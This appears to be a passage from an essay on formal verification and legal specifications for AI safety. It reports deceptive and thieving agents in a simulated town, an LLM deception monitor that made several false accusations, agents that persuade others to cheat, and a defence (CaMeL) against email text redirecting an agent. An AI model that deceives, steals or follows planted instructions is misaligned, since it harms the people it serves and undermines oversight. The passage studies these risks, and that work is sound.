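Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. It can at best guarantee the behaviour of an approximate model, and many of the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model well. Predicting a new molecule's effects on the human body, for example, would require an accurate model of human biology. Even a good model needs accurate data about its starting conditions, and that data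 is often unavailable. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will improve these models before the dangers arrive. A guarantee about one physical device does not automatically cover another, or even the same device after someone has altered it, so inspectors would have to keep checking devices.

Dalrymple and colleagues already accept part of the first objection, since they state their guarantees relative to a world model. A model can also allow for a wide range of outcomes, as a shield's model does, so it does not have to predict everything. The specification can also avoid the hardest science. For example, a laboratory could restrict its agents to an approved list of molecules instead of proving that a new molecule is harmless. That law is easy to check, but it prevents the agents from making anything new.

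This reply works less well for societies of agents, because agents may do much of the harm through permitted messages. A verifier can show that no agent calls the arson tool, but showing that no agent persuades another to cheat would require a model of how agents respond to what they read. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot judge whether a permitted message misleads its reader.

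Progress since 2024 has mostly been in software. Dantas and colleagues describe a program that checks fixed workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and another that used a language model to help prove 86% of a benchmark's programs correct. The second result counts against Dickson's doubt that AI would help in time, at least for proofs about software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, which stops untrusted data, such as the text of an incoming email, from changing what an agent does. On one benchmark, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security, while agents without any defence solved 84%, so the guarantee reduced performance relatively little. But none of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed guarantees the safety of an agent's whole task, and none of this work provides the models of biology or society that Dickson considered out of reach.

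### Human law as the specification

Another way to get a specification is to use existing human laws. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of legal requirements, even when the people they work for order them not to. Otherwise, the agents could become "henchmen" that commit crimes on command. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

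Human law has advantages over a list of rules written by a company. Legislatures debate it in public, it covers a vast number of situations, and courts settle disputes about what it means. But it is not a specification that a program can check. Terms such as "reasonable care" require judgement, many offences depend on what the offender intended, and courts usually decide only afterwards whether someone broke the law.

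In Emergence World, a program could count thefts by counting calls to the stealing tool, but Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for deception in everything the agents wrote. They then compared its accusations with the town's records. Of 28 accusations in the mixed town, 12 were confirmed, 7 were wrong and 9 could not be checked. Some of the wrong accusations were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.
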